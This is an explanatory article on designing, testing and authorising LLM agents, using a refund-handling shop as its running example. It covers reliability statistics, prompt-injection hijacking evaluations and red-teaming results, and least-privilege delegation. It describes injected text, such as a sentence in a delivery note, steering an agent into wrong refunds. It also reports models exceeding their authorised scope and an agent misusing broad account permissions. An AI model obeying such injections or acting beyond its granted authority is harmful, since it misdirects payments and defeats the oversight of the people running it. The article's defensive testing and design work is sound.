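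Wu and colleagues break each decision into a series of steps: observe, interpret, generate options, validate, select, authorise, act, and monitor or recover. Models mostly handle the early steps, while solvers, policy checks, separate execution programs or people usually handle the later ones. In LLMSched, for example, a model suggests ways to assign jobs to machines, and a conventional optimisation program adjusts them to respect capacity limits and dependencies between jobs. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model's responsibility generally extends further than its authority. It may specify an entire repair plan without having the right to carry it out.

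A few systems go further and give a model authority over some kinds of action but not others. ARM lets an agent select and run repairs, but only through an interface with a limited set of actions, some of which can require human approval. TAR responds automatically to low-risk security threats and passes serious ones to experts.

The review is better evidence of how researchers build these systems than of how well the division works. Most of the studies measure whether the model's output was valid or its decision was good, and fewer check whether the service recovered afterwards. These results can differ widely. In a system called AIM, generated repair scripts completed 71.9% of their tasks but fixed the fault in only 25% of cases. Most of the evidence from production systems concerns diagnosis, where the model changes nothing.

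Companies also tend to keep the sequence in code. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 16 of 20 case studies used workflows predefined by people, which interviewees attributed to a desire for control and human oversight. That could reflect sound engineering, or caution about models that have since improved. Settling this requires an experiment that varies only whether code or the model controls the sequence.

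### The COBOL experiment

Lwin and Kumar published the cleanest such experiment in May 2026. The task was to translate programs into Python from COBOL, a business language that many banks and governments still depend on. They used the NIST COBOL85 test suite, whose 382 programs average about 1,200 lines and come with tests that show whether a translation behaves like the original.

Lwin and Kumar compared fixed control with model control, keeping the prompts, tools, settings and source programs the same, and repeated the comparison with three models from 2025. Under fixed control, code applied the model's edits, then validated and tested the result, always in that order and with a set limit on retries. Under model control, the model chose among six tools, including one that ran any system command, and decided when to retry and when to stop.

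| Model | Control | Mean accuracy | Fully successful runs | 5th-percentile accuracy | Mean of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fixed | 0.966 | 0.902 | 0.959 | 0.953 |
| | Model | 0.964 | 0.918 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Fixed | 0.969 | 0.910 | 0.962 | 0.956 |
| | Model | 0.964 | 0.937 | 0.958 | 0.951 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Fixed | 0.961 | 0.872 | 0.951 | 0.943 |
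| | Model | 0.958 | 0.906 | 0.941 | 0.934 |

Accuracy is the share of tests on which the translation gives the same output as the original. A run is fully successful if the translation passes every test without crashing. The last two columns give the accuracy that all but the worst 5% of a program's runs reach and the average accuracy of its worst 10%.

Mean accuracy is almost equal under fixed and model control. Model control produces more fully successful runs, by 0.016 to 0.034, but fixed control does better on bad runs, by 0.003 to 0.010 at the 5th percentile. The means are close because model control's unsuccessful runs failed a larger share of their tests. Fully successful runs lose no accuracy, so dividing the total loss by the share of unsuccessful runs gives the average loss in an unsuccessful run. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 under fixed control, the loss is 0.034 and the share of unsuccessful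 runs is 0.098, so an unsuccessful run failed about 35% of its tests on average. Under model control, the figure is 44%. For the other two models, it rises from 34% under fixed control to 57% under model control, and from 30% to 45%.

Fixed control and model control differed far more in cost. For the most complex groups of programs, a successful translation took about 400,000 to 700,000 tokens under fixed control and 1.75 to 2.25 million under model control. In the group that reads and writes sequential files, that came to roughly $40 under fixed control and more than $140 under model control. The paper's headline figure of 3.5 times fewer tokens is a maximum, and the gap was smaller for many programs.

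The paper's abstract claims comparable accuracy, better worst-case robustness, less variation between runs and lower cost. The figures clearly support the claims about accuracy and cost. The robustness claim rests on differences of at most one percentage point, with no confidence intervals or significance test. The paper also doesn't state how many times each program ran, which matters because with ten runs the 5th percentile is close to the worst run. The differences are in the same direction for all three models on every measure, but three coin tosses would also match a quarter of the time. The paper introduces a measure of how consistently runs called the same tools but reports no results for it.

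The abstract leaves out the success rate, where model control leads by more than fixed control does on any accuracy measure. For a company that tests every translation and discards the failures, the success rate matters more than how badly a discarded translation failed. That company might still choose fixed control because it costs less, and the cost figures already include unsuccessful runs.

A separate table of test counts contains errors. The rows add up to 9,084 passed tests for fixed control and 9,029 for model control, but the printed totals are 9,006 and 8,986. The largest group has 4,369 tests for the original programs but 4,407 and 4,392 for the translations, although the suite is supposed to be the same. These counts are too unreliable to establish differences as small as the ones in question.

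The task also favours fixed code. As Lwin and Kumar acknowledge, translation has known stages, and tests show clearly whether each attempt succeeded. Model control still matched the fixed sequence, which is notable on such a task, but the result is little evidence of how the two would compare on work whose stages are unknown.

### Tasks that favour the model

Kumar and colleagues compared the two kinds of control on a wider range of work. They built fixed workflows for 19 tasks, including tax rules, medical calculations and travel planning, and then gave the same tools and model to an open loop. The workflows scored 0.64 on average and cost $0.70 per hundred examples, while the loop scored 0.56 and cost $1.66. The gaps were largest on questions about financial reports (0.75 against 0.32) and tax (0.50 against 0.15).

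The loop scored higher on seven tasks. One was customer service for a simulated online retailer, which is close to the shop's own problem, though the lead was small (0.56 against 0.52) and the loop cost about 50% more. The comparison is less even than the COBOL one. The researchers spent about six weeks building and tuning their systems, and they put what they learned about each task into the workflows, while the loop received only a default prompt. Some of the workflows' advantage therefore came from that knowledge, and a loop with the same procedure in its instructions might have closed part of the gap.

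The clearest result in favour of model control comes from another translation task. In *Workflows vs Agents for Code Translation*, Gray, Yotam and Udrea (2025) converted 42 signal-processing functions from MATLAB, a language for numerical work, into a language for designing chips. The first drafts were full of syntax errors. A fixed script repeatedly compiled and repaired each draft using a long expert prompt, while an agent received a short prompt and chose when to compile, look up examples or rewrite. With a mid-sized model, the share of functions good enough to simulate rose from 72.1% under the script to 95.3% under the agent, and the share that worked in the end rose from 33.5% to 42.1%. With the largest model, 53.5% worked under the script and 55.8% under the agent, but a script that always included the examples did best, at 58.1%.

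Control wasn't the only difference here either, because the agent also had shorter prompts and the software cleared most of the agent's history after each attempt. Gray and colleagues attribute much of the gain to looking up examples only when a repair had stalled. A programmer could write that rule as a single "if" statement, so the agent may have done better because the script lacked that branch.

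The case for model control should be strongest in open-ended research. *Deep Research Agents* (2025), a survey of systems that search for and synthesise information, argues that fixed workflows generalise poorly because every new kind of task needs its own pipeline. The COBOL, 19-task and MATLAB comparisons can't test this claim because each required someone to write a fixed workflow first, which limited them to tasks whose steps a person can write down. A fairer test would draw tasks at random from real requests and count those that no workflow covers as failures of the fixed system.

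For the shop, that test would use a month of real customer messages. If the compiled procedure settles nearly all of them and staff can handle the rest, an open loop would add little. If staff receive hundreds of odd cases a week, a loop could investigate those and end with a typed refund proposal for code or a person to approve.

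## How do you test a component whose path varies from run to run?

Before the shop uses such a loop with real customers, it needs to know how often the loop will pay the wrong person or refuse someone it should have paid. Most of the software around the model is ordinary code, and the usual ways of testing it still work.

### Tests that carry over

A unit test runs one piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. Engineers might use one to confirm that the refund tool rejects a negative amount and doesn't pay twice when a request is repeated. A contract test checks that two services agree on the form of their messages. If the orders team renames `days_since_delivery`, the contract test fails before any customer notices. Schema checks similarly verify the form of tool calls. Unit and contract tests don't involve the model, so engineers can run them after every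 change and expect the same result each time.

These tests covered nearly everything in the fixed refund program, because the code that joined the parts was six lines long and a tester could run every branch. The agent has no such code, so every tool can pass its tests while the agent refunds an order it never looked up or emails a customer about a payment that failed. Regression testing, which repeats old tests after each change, is therefore "necessary but not sufficient" for models, according to AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*. Testers have to run the whole agent many times to learn whether it calls the right tools in an acceptable order.

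### Repeated runs

If an agent handles a request correctly with probability p, and its runs are independent, the chance that all k runs succeed, which researchers write as pass^k, is p^k. With p = 0.95 and eight runs, this is 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k runs succeeds, which for the same agent is almost 1. Pass@k suits a company translating COBOL, which can produce eight versions and keep one that passes the tests. Pass^k is the better guide for the shop, because it can't issue eight refunds and keep the best one.

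The same multiplication applies to the steps within a run as to the eight web pages. An agent with 99% accuracy per step completes 50 steps without a mistake in 61% of runs (0.99⁵⁰), or fewer if accuracy falls as the history grows. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which five researchers filed with NIST in March, points out that current evaluations measure single tasks, but agents in real use work through long sessions where errors accumulate.

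Requests also differ in difficulty, which an average success rate doesn't show. Suppose one agent has a 95% chance of success on every request, while another always succeeds on 95% of requests and always fails on the rest. Both average 95%, but the first gets all eight runs right for 66% of requests, and the second does so for 95%. The second agent is much easier to manage, as the Princeton University filing argues, because it fails on a fixed group of tasks that people can identify. The shop could send those requests to staff.

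The filing's example of the other kind is an airline agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts and denies it on two. The researchers classify this as a security weakness even without an attacker, because the airline is enforcing its own policy inconsistently.

Failures can also be correlated. If the payments service goes down for an hour, or a provider updates the model overnight, hundreds of runs may fail for the same reason. Multiplying the individual failure probabilities would make this seem practically impossible, because it treats the runs as independent.

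### How many clean runs are enough

An agent that handles 300 test requests without a mistake could still have a true failure rate above zero. If the rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1%. In general, n independent runs without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. A bound of 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 clean runs. A single failure among the 3,000 raises the bound to about 0.16%.

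Three thousand runs would cost about $50 at the $1.66 per hundred examples that Kumar and colleagues paid for their open loop. Finding 3,000 different requests is harder. If the shop runs 30 saved messages a hundred times each, it learns a lot about those 30 messages. But if the agent's mistakes depend mainly on what the customer wrote, the shop has closer to 30 independent observations than 3,000, and the bound for new messages is closer to 3/30, or 10%. The saved messages also have to resemble future ones, and a set collected in June, for example, will contain few complaints about late Christmas presents.

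### Rules for the whole trajectory

A test also needs a definition of a mistake. Comparing each run with one expected sequence of calls would fail many runs that differ only in harmless ways. It makes more sense to write rules that every acceptable trajectory must satisfy, and to apply them to the recorded calls after each run. Three such rules for the shop might look like this:

```
seen = {}         # orders the agent has looked up
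paid_back = {}    # refunds so far, starting at 0 for each order

for call in trajectory:
    if call.name == "look_up_order" and call.succeeded:
        seen[call.order] = call.result
    if call.name == "refund_payment":
        fail unless call.order in seen
        fail unless seen[call.order].customer == signed_in_customer
        fail unless paid_back[call.order] + call.amount <= seen[call.order].amount_paid
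        if call.succeeded:
            paid_back[call.order] += call.amount
```

The agent must look up an order before it issues a refund, the order must belong to the customer, and the refunds must not total more than the customer paid. Otherwise, the agent can act in any sequence. When a run breaks a rule, the checker identifies the exact call that broke it, which helps an engineer far more than a low average score does.

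The $30 refund for the cracked kettle on day 41 passes all three rules. If the shop objects to late refunds, it has to add a fourth. An agent that refuses every customer also passes, so each test case needs a check on the outcome. For the kettle, the shop might accept either a single $30 refund or a referral to staff, provided that an email correctly describes what happened. Code can check the payment, but a person or another model has to read the email.

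Testers can't do any of this with real money, so they build a simulated environment with copies of the services, invented customers and a database that they reset before every run. Often another model plays the customer. The simulation also lets them create rare situations, such as a payments service that times out halfway through a refund. It is unsettled how realistic the simulation has to be. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading AI companies' industry body, asked NIST in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) to consider enabling adversarial tests in highly realistic production environments.

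The test cases also need checking. In τ-bench, a widely used public simulation, an agent serves an airline's customers and can change bookings, cancel flights and issue refunds. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24. They found considerably higher accuracy on the 26 tasks than on all 50.

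### How reliable agents are now

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Besides τ-bench, they used GAIA, a set of 165 general assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, and made tools fail at random with probability 0.2.

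Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months of releases, but reliability improved only a little. The overall reliability score averages consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. The score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Across runs, agents tended to choose a similar mix of actions but carry them out in a different order. They coped well with failing tools, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to approach a task.

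On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues also applied trajectory rules. A language model read each complete run and checked it for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, skipped identity checks and cases where a customer persuaded the agent to break the airline's policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The most recent models broke the rules much less often. The researchers acknowledge that a model acting as judge makes mistakes. For rules about amounts of money, code like the shop's checker is safer.

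Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a page on the group's online dashboard, reports an accuracy of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.795. GPT-5.2 ranks tenth of the 15 models for reliability. The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its runs that succeeded. Over five runs, a task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, a four-to-one split scores 0.36, and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. An average of 0.795 therefore means that roughly a fifth to a third of the tasks succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

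The same agent's safety score of 0.97 is less reassuring than it looks because it combines how often the agent broke a rule with how severe the violations were. The agent broke a rule in about 5% of tasks, and the average severity of those violations was 0.625, on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. The score is 1 minus the product of these two numbers, which is about 0.03. A company that issues refunds would learn more from seeing the two numbers separately.

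The Princeton University filing estimates that autonomous operation in critical infrastructure will likely require 99.9% to 99.999% reliability, "a threshold that no current agent comes close to meeting". The filing covered 14 models released up to late 2025. The study's final version added newer models and still found only small gains. By the rule of three, demonstrating 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and demonstrating 99.999% takes about 300,000.

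The filing doesn't derive the range, and much depends on what counts as a failure. An agent that hands 2% of its cases to a person scores at most 98% on a benchmark, but those cases may do no harm. The industrial safety standards that the researchers cite are a better model because they set targets for dangerous failures. Even so, an agent that fails two in five tasks on a simulated airline desk is very far from meeting either kind of target.

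A kettle shop needs much less. If it handles 1,000 claims a month and mistakenly refunds $30 on 1% of them, it loses $300 a month, which may be less than the cost of the staff time the agent saves.

### Attackers who retry and adapt

That calculation assumes mistakes happen at random. An attacker looks for a message that causes a mistake, sends it again and may tell other people about it. One success can be enough, so the attacker's chances follow pass@k. If each attempt works 1% of the time, independently, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success.

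The best-known demonstration is *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that evaluates AI models. CAISI used AgentDojo, a public framework that gives an agent an ordinary task and hides a malicious instruction in the data the agent reads. The strongest attack already in the framework succeeded 11% of the time against an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the framework's tasks to develop new attacks for that model. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back. The new attacks also worked in three simulated settings they weren't designed for.

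The model is long out of date, but the gap between 11% and 81% still matters for anyone reading a security score. The 11% figure measured the model's resistance to attacks that were already public, and the 81% figure its resistance to people trying to beat that particular model.

CAISI also found that retrying raised the average success rate across five malicious tasks from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly succeed, so some tasks must have been far harder to trigger than others. CAISI therefore recommends reporting each task separately. Getting the agent to run a malicious script often worked and would do serious damage. Large-scale data theft worked much less often, but a single success could do more damage.

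Newer models resist known attacks much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives results on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan took 1,804 attacks from public competitions, choosing ones that worked on several models. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
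|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, had an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The figures for Fable 5.1 are based on five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. Its rate was highest where the agent operated a computer through its screen (4.1% within 15 attempts) and 0.0% where the agent only called tools, as the shop's agent does.

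These results come from a fixed set of attacks, so the 1.0% is comparable to CAISI's 11%, not its 81%. Anthropic leaves out models that were targets in the competitions, because attacks tailored to a model make it score worse. The rates also depend on which attacks are in the set. For Opus 5, The Decoder reported 2.0% within 15 attempts when the model came out, and the September figure is 4.8%, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports.

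A score of zero can be just as unreliable. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent that recorded no successful injections in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. A researcher then tried a targeted attack, which succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. The rule of three would put the upper bound on the success rate for the original 720 runs at 0.4%, but that bound applies only to the 72 scenarios tested, which did not include the researcher's attack.

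Public competitions come closer to real conditions because the attackers can adapt. In CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model. Success rates varied sharply between models, and more capable models weren't always more robust. Attacks that beat the more robust models usually worked on less robust ones too, but the reverse wasn't true. A company with a small testing budget should therefore start with attacks that have worked on the most robust models.

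Adaptive attempts also account for most of the remaining cases where users succeed in jailbreaking a model (making it break its own rules), according to *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026).

The setting can affect the risk of prompt injection as much as the model does. VentureBeat compared figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have replaced. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed. Against an agent operating a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%.

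No feasible number of runs can establish that an adaptive attacker will fail. The shop can more reliably answer the narrower question of what the surrounding code would allow if an attack on the model succeeded. Testers replace the model with a short script that sends the most damaging tool calls they can think of, such as refunds on other people's orders, and record which ones the code lets through. Because the test doesn't use the model, it is as repeatable as a unit test.

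### Retesting after a change

Test results apply only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and surrounding code that was tested. AWS advises repeating evaluations when any of these changes. The Princeton University researchers say companies should also retest at regular intervals, because model providers release updates frequently. They found that newer models aren't always more reliable.

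Even a change of wording can affect when the model calls a tool. If someone edits the refund tool's description from "refund a payment" to "resolve a complaint by refunding a payment", the code is the same and every unit test still passes, but the model may now call the tool when a customer complains about slow delivery.

A new model can behave very differently from an older one. OpenAI tested whether models stay within their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, exceeded that scope in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

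Assessments of the same upgrade can also conflict. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian institute, concluded from Anthropic's own document that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections (*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). They saw comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Both accounts of Mythos 5 could be right, because a model can improve against one set of attacks and get worse against another, so the shop has to repeat the tests that resemble its own use.

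The code around the model can also affect test results. *HAL*, Princeton University's public leaderboard for agents, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did drastically better on one benchmark inside Claude Code than inside the team's earlier software. The difference grew when the team corrected grading errors by hand. To make such causes traceable, Mandl and colleagues recommend recording the prompt, model version, sampling settings, tool configuration and permissions before each run, and keeping them fixed until it ends.

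Comparing two versions takes more runs than many teams would expect. If the old version succeeds 95% of the time and the new one 90%, the shop needs about 430 independent runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If the new version's rate is 93%, it needs about 2,200 of each. With one pass through a small test set, chance can hide a real decline or produce a false one. The coding agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested varied in success rate by more than five percentage points between runs on the same 500 tasks, with nothing changed. Trajectory rules are more sensitive to some changes, because a single payment without a lookup is a clear fault even if the average success rate hasn't moved.

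Simulated customers leave out much of what real customers do, so the last stage of testing takes place in live use. AWS describes a staged release in which the agent first recommends high-consequence actions and a person decides on each one. The company deploying the agent records each recommendation, decision and outcome. If the decisions consistently match the recommendations, people can move to reviewing actions after the fact, and later the agent can act alone. AWS advises giving the agent this autonomy separately for each type of operation and being ready to withdraw it.

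The first stage gives the shop evidence that saved messages lack, because the requests are real and all different. If staff agree with 300 successive recommendations to refund within thirty days, the rule of three puts the rate of disagreement for that kind of refund below about 1%. This figure is reliable only if staff review each recommendation carefully, and AWS warns that people who must approve too many actions start to approve by reflex. The shop could measure this by including a few recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many the staff catch. When the shop switches to a new model, refunds should go back to the first stage until that model has its own record, because the 300 decisions are evidence about the old one.

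## Whose authority does the model act with, and how narrow can it be made?

Once the shop lets the agent issue refunds without waiting for staff, the agent needs permission to use the payments service. For the fixed refund program, an engineer can read the permissions off the code:

```
refund-program may call:
    orders.look_up
    payments.refund
    email.send
anything else: refuse
```

Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its task needs. The list of permitted calls is complete because the code contains no other calls. If a programmer later adds a call to the warehouse service, one review can cover both the new line and the rule that permits it. If a call is refused because it isn't on the list, the program has either a bug or an intruder.

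An engineer can list all of a microservice's permissions in advance, but not an agent's, because what an agent needs depends on the next message. The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) makes the same contrast. Records of past runs show which tools the agent has used, not which ones the next message will require.

If an engineer allows the agent too few tools, it gets stuck on the unusual cases that were the reason for using an agent. Allowing every tool gives payment rights to runs that don't need them. If 700 of the shop's 1,000 monthly messages are only questions about where a parcel is, then 700 runs a month can issue refunds without needing that ability, and an attacker could exploit it by injecting a sentence into any of them.

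In their NIST concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how an organisation can keep an agent to least privilege if nobody can fully foresee, at deployment, what it will have to do. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's description of a conference session on the feedback, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which runs the project, has published a summary of the comments and is still collecting feedback.

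### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into executable code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

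Hardy points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it but became wrong when the compiler received the extra permission. From then on, the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user and its own directory permission, and had no way to specify which to use for a particular file.

In the shop, the agent is in the compiler's position. Customers can't call the payments service, but the agent can refund any order because any customer might write in. Suppose a customer reports a cracked kettle and gives the number of a friend's order, 5120. If the model outputs a refund call for that order, the payments service confirms that the caller is the refund agent and issues the refund. The call uses the shop's permission, even though the order number came from someone with no right to issue refunds. A courier could cause the same thing by hiding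 a sentence in a delivery note.

Tymshare's first fix was a system call that let the compiler "switch hats", or choose which of its two authorities to use before opening a file. An attempt to open the billing file on the user's authority would then fail. This became awkward when some programs turned out to need more than two authorities. In an agent, ordinary code has to choose the authority, because injected text could change the model's choice, as it can its other outputs.

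Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and give permission to use it. The user would hand the compiler a capability for one output file, and the compiler couldn't use a typed file name to gain access to anything. Similarly, after a customer signs in, the shop's code could find that customer's orders and give the agent one reference for each. The refund tool would accept nothing else, so a message about order 5120 couldn't produce a payment, however persuasive it was. The customer could still talk the agent into an undeserved refund on their own order.

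Hardy, who was the senior architect at the company behind one capability-based system, reports that such systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones built on access lists, because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms.

### Service accounts, impersonation and delegation

Companies that use ordinary accounts and tokens can give an agent authority in three ways. The quickest is a shared service account, an account that belongs to software rather than a person and that several programs may use. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that, to meet a tight deadline, connects a purchasing agent through an existing account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has awarded contracts without competition, renewed others at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details, all within the account's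 permissions.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies raise the same concern in their guidance. Enterprise Security Tech reports that a compromised agent with excessive permissions could approve payments or alter contracts and still look legitimate in the logs.

Under impersonation, the agent signs in as a particular person, using that person's password or a token that names only them. The agent can do everything that person can, including things unrelated to the task, but nothing more. The receiving service can't tell the agent from the person. Impersonation suits the refund process badly because an agent that impersonates the customer can't issue a refund, and one that impersonates a member of the refunds team can refund every order in the shop.

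Delegation means acting with authority granted by another person or program, and recording both parties. For example, a payments service that receives a request from "the refund agent, on behalf of customer 882" can apply rules to both the agent and the customer.

| Arrangement | Identity that the payments service receives | Outer limit on the agent | Effect of cutting off the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
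| Shared service account | The account | Everything the account may do | Other programs on the account stop too |
| Impersonation | The user | Everything the user may do | The user needs new credentials |
| Delegation | The user and the agent | What the rules for both allow | Only the agent stops |

### The overlap of three permissions

With both parties identified, the shop can calculate a narrower permission. If each permission is a set of allowed actions, then

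effective permission = (what the user may do) ∩ (what the agent may do) ∩ (what the task needs)

where ∩ keeps only the actions that appear in every set. For the cracked kettle, the sets might be:

- Customer 882 may receive refunds on orders 4417 and 3902, up to the $60 and $25 paid.
- The agent may issue refunds of up to $50 on any order.
- The task concerns one kettle from order 4417, which cost $30.

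The overlap is a refund of up to $30 on order 4417. If the shop left out the task, the agent could refund $50 on that order and $25 on order 3902. If it left out the customer as well, the agent could refund $50 on any customer's order.

Customers have no access to the payments service, so under that service's existing rules the overlap with the customer's set would be empty, and the agent could never pay anyone. The shop has to define a separate right for customers to receive refunds on their own orders. The authority to pay still comes from the shop, as the compiler's directory permission came from Tymshare, and the customer's identity limits where the agent can use it.

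The task's set of permissions is the hardest to write because the task doesn't exist until the message arrives. If the model derives the set from the message, injected text can enlarge it. If code assigns a standard set to each category of request, injected text can at most move the run into another category, but each set has to be broad enough for the most difficult cases in its category.

SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a reply to NIST from a digital-identity company, proposes a way to avoid having to predict which capabilities an agent will need. It separates an agent's lasting identity, which an organisation uses for accountability, from short-lived capabilities for one task or session. An agent that needs more capabilities submits a request that a reviewer can understand without further context. The reviewer is a person, or another agent that a person has authorised to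 approve such requests.

The shop's agent could therefore start every run with permission only to read the signed-in customer's orders. When the model outputs a refund call, code requests permission for that one refund, and the permission expires a minute later. The shop doesn't have to predict at deployment which actions the agent will need, because it decides on each permission once the action is known.

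However, even a permission this narrow can authorize the wrong action. If the authorization software grants whatever the model's output requests, it will grant a request to refund the wrong order. Code outside the model has to compare the request with facts such as who placed the order.

SpruceID acknowledges that least privilege is difficult when an agent's methods are unpredictable. It proposes writing permissions in a language that supports formal verification, such as Cedar, so that an organisation can analyse everything an agent's permissions allow. The shop could then learn, before a customer does, that its agent can refund strangers' orders, but it couldn't determine how much access the next complaint will need. SpruceID sells technology of this kind and gives no measurements. It suggests that NIST compare credential-based capabilities with conventional delegation for security, scalability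 and overhead, which would be a useful test.

### What each part of the machinery adds

Most of the available mechanisms build on OAuth 2.0, a standard in which an authorization server issues tokens that programs present to other services to show they have permission. The table lists the main mechanisms and their status in late 2026.

| Part | What it adds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Proof of which program is calling | Published specification |
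| OAuth token exchange | A token that names both user and agent | Finished standard, 2020 |
| Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) | A link between a token and its holder's private key | Finished standard, 2023 |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Details such as the order and the amount | Finished standard, 2023 |
| Transaction Tokens | The original request's context, carried through a chain of services | Draft |
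| Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) | Program identity that works across different systems | Drafts |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | A way for a company's sign-in system to vouch for a user to another application | Draft |
| Model Context Protocol authorization | Rules for using OAuth between agents and tool servers | Published revision, July 2026 |

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives a running program a name, such as `spiffe://shop.example/refund-agent`, and a short-lived certificate or token to prove it. Software such as SPIRE first checks facts about the program, such as which machine and container it runs in, so developers don't have to store a password in the agent's settings. But two copies of the agent that serve different customers normally present the same name, and the name doesn't change when text in a delivery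 note redirects one of them.

Token exchange adds the customer. The agent sends the authorization server two tokens, the customer's and its own, and if the server's policy allows the combination, it returns a new token for the payments service. The main fields might look like this:

```
{ "sub": "customer-882",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://shop.example/refund-agent" },
  "aud": "payments",
  "exp": 1796480460 }
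```

The token's "sub" field identifies the person the call is made for, and "act" identifies the program making it. The "aud" field restricts the token to one service, and "exp" sets when it expires. The standard also permits impersonation, in which the token omits "act", so using the standard doesn't guarantee delegation.

An agent can also pass work to another agent. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that one agent may act for several parties within a single task and give subagents permissions derived from its own. Token exchange can record the chain of agents by placing each earlier agent inside the "act" field of the next. Under the standard, however, a service bases its decision only on the token's top-level fields and the current agent, and treats the record of earlier agents as informational. A longer chain therefore doesn't narrow permissions unless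 the authorization server narrows the token at each exchange.

Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. DPoP ties a token to a private key and requires a fresh signature with every request, so a thief who copies the token from a log can't use it without the key. A short lifetime limits the damage if the thief gets both. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, and *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) describes them as joint guidance with CISA. These measures help protect against token theft, but they don't solve the confused deputy problem, because an agent misled by an injected sentence still has its own key and can validly sign a harmful request.

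A conventional OAuth token carries scopes, short labels such as "refunds" that don't distinguish one order from another. Rich Authorization Requests add a structured description:

```
{ "type": "refund",
  "order_number": "4417",
  "max_amount": "30.00" }
```

This is enough to express the overlap calculated for the kettle. The authorization server has to understand the fields and the payments service has to enforce them, so the teams behind both must agree on what a refund permission contains. Many companies may not have done that work. The OpenID Foundation, an industry standards body, says in its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that users and agents expect fine-grained results from access systems that are still maturing.

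A refund may also involve services that the agent never calls. The payments service might call a ledger with a request that doesn't identify the customer or the agent. The Transaction Tokens specification would carry that context along the chain in a short-lived signed token. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, the specification is also meant to help ensure that permissions shrink as one component delegates to another.

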